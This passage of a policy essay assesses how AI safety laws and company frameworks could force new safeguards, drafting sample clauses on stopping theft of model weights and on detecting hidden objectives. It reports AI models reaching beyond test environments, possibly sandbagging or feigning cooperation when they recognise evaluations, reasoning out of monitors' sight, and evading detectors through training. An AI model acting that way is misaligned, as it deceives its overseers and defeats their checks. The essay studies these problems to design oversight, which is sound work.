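The February 2026 change went much further. Anthropic had concluded that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards the most capable models would need. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

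A technology-forcing law can run into the same problem when its target proves unachievable. The suspension clause in the 1970 exhaust law required car makers to show an outside official that they had tried to meet the target. At Anthropic, the company's leaders proposed the policy change and its board approved it, in consultation with a trust that helps oversee the company.

The current policy promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

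- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when competitive pressure would probably be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

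Anthropic also promises that if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. Like Japan's Top Runner programme, which used the most efficient television on sale to set the future minimum for efficiency, this promise relies on technology that another company has already developed.

### Goals with dates

The 2026 policy also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". One goal had most features of a technology-forcing standard. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic was to have its own method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, and the method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses combined. Anthropic called this a research problem and was only moderately confident of success.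 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal on October 6, 2026, with an automated system.

The example suggests that a dated target can also work for AI safety research, at least when progress is measurable. But Anthropic chose the goal, expected to reach it and judged the result. Another goal was only to launch some security research projects, which Anthropic had done by April.

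SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents. If it misses a roadmap goal, it therefore probably does not break the law unless it made the same promise in those documents or misled people about the risk.

Anthropic has recently gone further than any of these laws requires. In November 2026 it activated part of its safety policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

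This is evidence against the strong version of the cap claim, because Anthropic held back products it could legally have sold. It is weaker evidence against the weak version, that effort stops at whatever the law demands, because Anthropic may expect stricter rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes new legislation and presents the company's voluntary measures as a first step towards following it. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. A company that pauses general release can also continue to build stronger models.

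### OpenAI and the problem of rivals

OpenAI has changed its promises in a similar way. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from further developing one whose risk remained above "high". The April 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

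OpenAI made this change ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Both companies had concluded that they might not be able to keep a strict promise if a rival ignored it. A law that bound all developers would remove much of that difficulty, though not the technical one. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

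### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls should monitor what models can do and ensure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

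The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to a Reuters report, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to these dates:

- By December 31, 2026, they will form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls.
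- By January 31, 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for the controls. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees meet to review compliance.

A company can meet all these deadlines without making a model safer, because none of them comes with a required level of performance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The audits could still be useful, since an outsider may find failures that a company has missed or played down.

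The accord also carries only a weak threat of regulation. Its text says the measures might eventually become law, but Trump has resisted new AI safety rules. He called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

### How the requirements compare

| Requirement | Legally binding? | Who decides how safe is safe enough? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its safety code | The Act is, the code is voluntary | Mostly the company, subject to regulators | Procedural, with technology-following duties on testing |
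| California's SB 53 | Yes | The company | Procedural |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The company, unless officials write stricter rules | Procedural |
| California's SB 1047 | No, vetoed | The law, but only as "unreasonable risk" | Possibly technology-forcing |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to early 2026 | No | The company | Like a forcing standard, but voluntary |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | No | The company, partly by comparison with rivals | Mostly procedural, with some ambitious dated goals |
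| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | No | The company, which may adjust to rivals | Like a forcing standard, but voluntary and adjustable |
| White House accord | No | The company | Procedural |

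## How an AI safety requirement could be written to force technology

No AI safety law now in force requires more protection than developers can already provide. A legislature that wanted to demand more would have to choose what to measure, what level to require and by what date. It would also have to decide who tests for compliance, how to penalise failure and who may postpone the rule. Most proposals for stricter AI rules leave some of these choices open.

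### Six choices

A requirement that an AI system be "safe" is too vague to test. In the 1972 airbag case, the Sixth Circuit insisted on a test that gives the same result under the same conditions. A workable AI rule therefore needs a narrower property that an outsider can observe, such as whether a hired team can steal a copy of a model. The rule should require more than anything in ordinary use achieves, but no more than somebody has already shown at pilot scale.

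The law should set a calendar date for compliance, because a duty that starts only when a safeguard exists can discourage companies from producing it, as with New Jersey's smart gun law. The regulator should also choose the testers, because a company can pick lenient ones.

The penalty has to cost a company more than the safeguard would, but officials must be willing to impose it. A threat to ban a company from training its next model is more believable than a threat to switch off a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, because the ban would let existing customers keep their service.

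A suspension clause, like the one in the 1970 exhaust law, protects everyone if the target turns out to be impossible, but a late postponement penalises the company that prepared best. A drafter can reduce that risk by barring postponement once one company has passed the test.

### Red lines, risk limits and proofs

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in a statement for Senator Chuck Schumer that developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators" that their systems are safe. He favours red lines, which are specific things an AI system must never do, such as breaking into other computers.

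The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) separates limits on how people use AI from limits on what AI systems do by themselves. Limits on a system's own behaviour are the ones that could force technology. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

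There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes it from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a case about French nuclear tests. He reasoned that when damage may be irreversible, the party creating the danger should have to show that its activity is safe, because that party holds most of the information.

A rule that nobody can yet satisfy would ban every new model as soon as it took effect. Russell may accept that result, since he thinks dangerous systems should stay off the market until someone can show they are safe. But if its whole AI industry failed the test, a government would probably accept weaker proof. To force technology, the rule would need to define adequate proof and set a deadline for companies to produce it.

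Red lines are also hard to draw. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines would work as a limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A former employee of a leading laboratory called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". One researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk behind it.

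A numerical limit on risk would be more precise. Russell has said that the chance of catastrophe should be below 1 in 100 million a year, according to a podcast summary by Shortform (2025). No feasible amount of testing could show this directly. If a system runs for *n* years without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. Reaching 1 in 100 million would therefore take about 300 million years without a catastrophe, or running 300 million identical, independent systems for a year without one.

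Nuclear engineers get around this by calculating how likely each part is to fail and how failures could combine. That requires knowing how failures arise, which developers mostly don't know for AI models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments set the thresholds and developers submit safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It suggests that companies might compete to produce the best safety cases and improve their methods as they do. This is plausible if officials can judge how good the arguments are, so the paper also recommends that governments build up that expertise.

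In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell goes further and calls for formal mathematical guarantees that AI systems are beneficial. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, doubt that anyone can provide them for current models. They point out that even proving that a language model will always start a sentence with a capital letter is an NP-complete problem, a kind for which nobody has an efficient general method. That result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not rule out a proof about a particular model. A bigger obstacle may be defining harm mathematically.

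### A federal minimum that can rise

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for a federal law by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), covers more of the practical details. The law would apply to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but a regulator would set minimum standards for five areas of risk, including hacking and loss of control over AI.

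Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The developer should stop further work or use during any dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate. The regulator would review the minimum periodically and could never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

The blueprint allows technology-forcing standards without requiring any. Its key sentence is "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it", so the regulator could ask for more than anyone has achieved. But in ARI's own example, a developer demonstrates a stronger measure and the regulator then requires it of everyone. This could produce the ratchet effect, although examiners inside the company would make improvements harder to hide.

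A minimum that can never fall is more credible, because companies cannot gain by lobbying to lower it. It may also make the regulator timid about setting standards, since it could not relax one that proved impossible to meet. Companies could still wait for the scheme to expire, which it does after nine years unless Congress renews it.

### A sample clause on stolen models

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A clause on protecting the weights might read:

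> From January 1, 2029, the developer of a covered model must be able to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. Each year the regulator will hire teams to make ten attempts to remove a decoy file as large as the weights. Each team will have five skilled hackers, $1 million, three months and the help of one employee with ordinary access. If any attempt succeeds, the developer must pay 3% of its annual revenue and may not start training a more capable model until it passes a new test. The regulator may postpone the date once, by six months, if no developer has passed and a developer requesting the delay shows that it made every reasonable effort.

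The attacker in this clause is much weaker than the most capable state hackers, and RAND found that nobody can yet keep those hackers out. The clause names a dishonest employee because a company writing its own standard can exclude such people from the threats it covers, as Anthropic did with sophisticated insiders in 2025.

Engineers already know many of the necessary methods. They can require two people to approve access to the weights, keep the weights encrypted while a chip uses them, and limit how much data leaves the building. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte. A thief who could copy out no more than one gigabyte a day unnoticed would need almost three years to steal it. The new work would be making these measures function together without slowing the company's researchers too much.

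A penalty of 3% of revenue is large enough to matter. Suppose the upgrade costs $300 million and the developer has annual revenue of $20 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million would have no effect, but the 3% penalty would be $600 million. The company should therefore upgrade if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 50%, and the ban on training would lower that threshold.

If all ten attempts fail, and the attempts are independent, the regulator can be 95% sure only that such an attack succeeds less than about 26% of the time. Hired testers also cannot threaten an employee's family, as real thieves might. Because of these limits, inspectors would also have to examine the design of the security system.

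The standard usefully gets stricter by itself. A team with $1 million can do more each year as AI hacking tools improve, so developers have to keep improving their defences. This could also make the clause harder to meet than lawmakers intended, which is a reason to keep the option of one postponement.

The clause resembles the vinyl chloride limit of 1974 and would have a fair chance of working. Companies could combine many known methods and measure their progress, and they would face the consequences themselves if they failed.

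### A sample clause on hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal that a model's behaviour serves but its answers do not reveal. Training might produce one by accident, or someone might add one deliberately. No known method finds such objectives reliably.

The most direct approach is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey says his team at Anthropic moved from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey considers the newer tools useful but not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

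Still, some laboratory results are promising. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the words must carry much of the original information. AI investigators with this tool did better than those without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a plausible explanation may be wrong.

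A law that required reliable detection by 2029 would be a gamble on further research, like the cellulosic fuel mandate. A more robust clause would restrict what developers can do until they succeed:

> From January 1, 2028, a covered model may not carry out any task on the high-stakes list without a person's approval. The restriction ends for a developer whose detection method passes the regulator's test. For the test, an independent laboratory will train a secret objective into 100 copies of the developer's model and give another 100 copies harmless training. The method must identify at least 95 of the first group and wrongly flag no more than two of the second. The developer may not use the method to train its models.

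The list might include changing the software that trains or monitors AI systems. Stanovsky and colleagues likewise recommend human oversight for high-risk uses, because they do not think tests can guarantee how a model will behave.

The restriction would be expensive, which gives developers a reason to do the research. If a company's AI agents take 100,000 such actions a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 2,100 people checking eight hours a day. At $200,000 each, they would cost more than $400 million a year. The clause would have to stop companies from saving money by hurrying the checks. ARI proposes to count oversight as meaningful only if reviewers have enough time and information to assess each action properly.

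Unlike New Jersey's smart-gun law, this clause rewards the developer that finds a solution, by lifting a burden from it. It also doesn't need a provision for suspending it, because any company can use people to meet the restriction while it works on the technology.

Testing on 100 altered copies makes an inadequate method very unlikely to pass by luck. A method that finds 80% of hidden objectives would pass that part of the test about once in 50,000 tries. If the laboratory altered only ten copies and required a method to find all ten hidden objectives, the same method would pass about once in nine tries.

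But objectives that a laboratory plants in a model may differ from those that arise by accident. NHTSA's original airbag test had a similar gap because it used an average-sized dummy. The laboratory would need to keep changing how it plants objectives, and even then passing the test would be only moderate evidence about real models.

The last sentence of the clause deals with a subtler problem, which arises when a developer keeps adjusting a model until the detector finds nothing. The adjustments may remove the objective, or they may only teach the model to represent it in a way the detector misses. In the second case, the developer would have unintentionally created a kind of defeat device.

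### Tests that predict, and models that recognise them

Stanovsky and colleagues object that AI safety has no agreed measure because no theory connects test results with later behaviour. By contrast, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, since the forces are smaller. They imagine a talking toy that refuses every dangerous request in a test, but only because each one contains the word "help". The toy might answer a dangerous request without that word.

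This is a serious problem for any rule that tries to certify a whole model as safe. It matters less for the theft clause, which tests a company's security, although surviving one attack does not prove the system would survive another. The objection largely holds for hidden objectives, so the clause offers companies a smaller reward for passing than a general certificate of safety would.

Measurement is harder still when a model can tell that it is being tested. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that such a model may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, or appear more cooperative than it is. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not mean that it behaved differently as a result. In tests of two earlier Claude models, UK AISI found no spontaneous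 attempts to sabotage safety research, but said it could not rule out that the models' awareness of the test explained this.

Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

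Regulators have two partial remedies. They can examine records of real use, much as on-road testing exposed Volkswagen's cheating, or they can examine the model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. A rule could require developers to run such a check and discount the results of any test the model recognised.

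### Speed, irreversible harm and rivals

AI may also change so fast that a legislature setting a target five years ahead could end up regulating a kind of model that nobody sells any more. Both sample clauses reduce this risk by describing a result instead of a method. Fast development also makes short deadlines more reasonable. ITIF notes that makers of refrigeration equipment take five years or more to design a product, whereas Anthropic took less than eight months to reach its goal of outperforming outside testers.

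A more troubling objection is that some AI failures may be permanent. When the EPA delayed its exhaust limits, the result was another year of dirtier cars. But nobody can recall stolen model weights once copies have spread, and a dangerous model could do great harm before the deadline for a safeguard arrives. A technology-forcing standard with a distant deadline is therefore not enough by itself, which is why the clause on hidden objectives imposes its restriction early.

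ARI would also let senior officials halt dangerous work immediately. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the evidence may not appear until it is too late to prevent the harm.

Developers who moved abroad to avoid a strict rule would gain little if it applied to every model sold in the country, as car standards apply to imports. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, and officials could stop the use of a dangerous one by suspending its registration. Neither the sales rule nor the register would reach a foreign company that used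 its model only in its own country, or a criminal who downloaded a model.

Because there are few leading developers, they could also more easily agree to call a target impossible, much as groups of car makers coordinated over smog devices and diesel exhaust. The law could let developers share safety research but forbid them to coordinate what they tell the regulator about feasibility. The rule that one company's success ends all postponements would also help, because each company would worry that a rival might pass.

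### Twelve conditions applied to AI

ITIF drew its twelve conditions for a rule to spur innovation from environmental regulation, so the comparison with AI is only rough.

| Condition | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|
| Companies expect compliance to be expensive | Yes, under either sample clause |
| There are many promising technical routes | Yes for protecting weights, doubtful for hidden objectives |
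| Companies have money to spare for research | Mostly, since developers have large budgets |
| The industry is competitive | Yes, although it has few leading companies |
| Moving abroad is difficult | Partly, if the rule covers all sales in a large market |
| Higher authorities are unlikely to relax the rule | No in the United States, where the president has resisted new AI safety rules |
| The threat of enforcement is credible | Not yet |
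| The government also supports the technology | Partly, through public institutes |
| The rule sets a result and not a method | The drafter can choose this |
| Companies and regulators exchange information openly | Limited, because much of the research is secret |
| Regulators understand the industry well | Improving, but developers know far more |
| Companies expect rules to get stricter | Uncertain |

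ITIF warns that no condition or combination of conditions guarantees innovation, and it advises policymakers to look first at the conditions they cannot control. Most of these are fairly favorable for AI, because the companies are rich, inventive and fiercely competitive. The technical routes are less favorable, which is a strong reason to treat the two sample clauses differently.

The main weakness is political. A company that expects the next administration to cancel a rule has little reason to spend $300 million to meet it. Congress could help by writing the deadline and the required level into the law, as it did for car exhaust in 1970, so that an agency could not delay the requirement on its own.

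Public money could improve the other weak conditions. The EPA helped pay for three pilot plants that tested competing scrubbers for power stations, and ITIF credits the programme with bringing the rule's cost far below the industry's forecasts. Governments could similarly pay for the altered models that the hidden-objectives test requires, and let researchers practise on them before the rule takes effect.

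### Why a weak rule in the wrong place can backfire

Legislators may find it easier to regulate the hospitals, banks and software firms that adapt AI models than the few powerful companies that create them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows how such regulation could make AI less safe. In its model, a general developer builds an AI system with some level of safety, then a specialist firm adapts it and can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue.

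Suppose each point of safety earns two companies $2 million, which they split equally, and adding *x* points costs the company that adds them *x*²/2 million dollars. Without regulation, each company adds one point, because adding more would cost it more than the $1 million it receives per point.

| Rule | Points added by developer | Points added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
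|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | $1.8 million | $0.18 million |
| Developer must reach 1.2, specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | $1.68 million | $1.68 million |

The rule in the second row does harm even though the product was already safer than it requires. The developer knows that the specialist will have to reach 1.8 whatever happens, so it can stop paying for safety and still collect its share of the revenue. The specialist then does all the work, earns almost nothing and has no reason to go beyond the minimum.

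In the third row, both companies have to do more safety work, and both earn more. Without a rule, each ignores the benefit of its safety work to the other, so both do too little. The rule commits each to an amount of safety work that is profitable only if the other also complies.

The model assumes that safety earns money and that officials can measure it on a single scale, so it is little help in predicting whether a rule would produce new technology. It does suggest that a forcing standard should bind the companies best placed to invent the safeguard. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) adds the practical reason that firms adapting an AI model may lack the access they need to fix it, or may disable its safety features by accident.

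### Who could prove that a safeguard works

AI regulators would benefit from a witness like Engelhard, the catalyst maker whose test results contradicted the car makers in 1972.

For the security of model weights, the candidates include chip makers, cloud companies and security firms. All of them could sell more if the rule took effect, and they could demonstrate their products without a developer's permission. But some depend on the leading developers as customers or have invested in them, so they may be less outspoken than Engelhard was.

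Detecting hidden objectives is harder for outsiders because they need access to the inside of a model. Much of the leading research comes from developers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of their tool for several models that anyone can download, so independent researchers can build on their work. But a method that works on those models may not work on a more capable one that its developer keeps private.

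A rival developer could also offer evidence that the requirement can be met, as Honda did when its engine met the 1975 limits. It would have a motive to do so if the rule put its competitors at a disadvantage, so the regulator would have to check its evidence carefully.

Organisations that only evaluate models have less to gain from the answer, but they currently depend on the companies they assess. METR, a research group that tests AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove parts of it. Anthropic removed nothing, METR did not change its conclusions, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected later reviews to have different terms. A legal requirement could not rest on a review that the company could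 suppress.

ARI says no healthy market for independent AI inspection exists yet, and wants the government to do the inspections until one develops. After that, developers would pay inspectors through a fund the regulator controls, and no inspector could earn more than a set share of its income from any one developer. Hadfield sees a larger role for private companies, which would compete to invent better ways of regulating AI.

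Inspectors can show that a safeguard fails, but they may not have a better one. The regulator could therefore open the hidden-objectives test to anyone with a detection method, including universities and start-ups, and run it on models it holds. If an outsider passed, developers could no longer say the task was impossible, and they would have a reason to buy the outsider's method instead of paying thousands of people to approve their models' actions.
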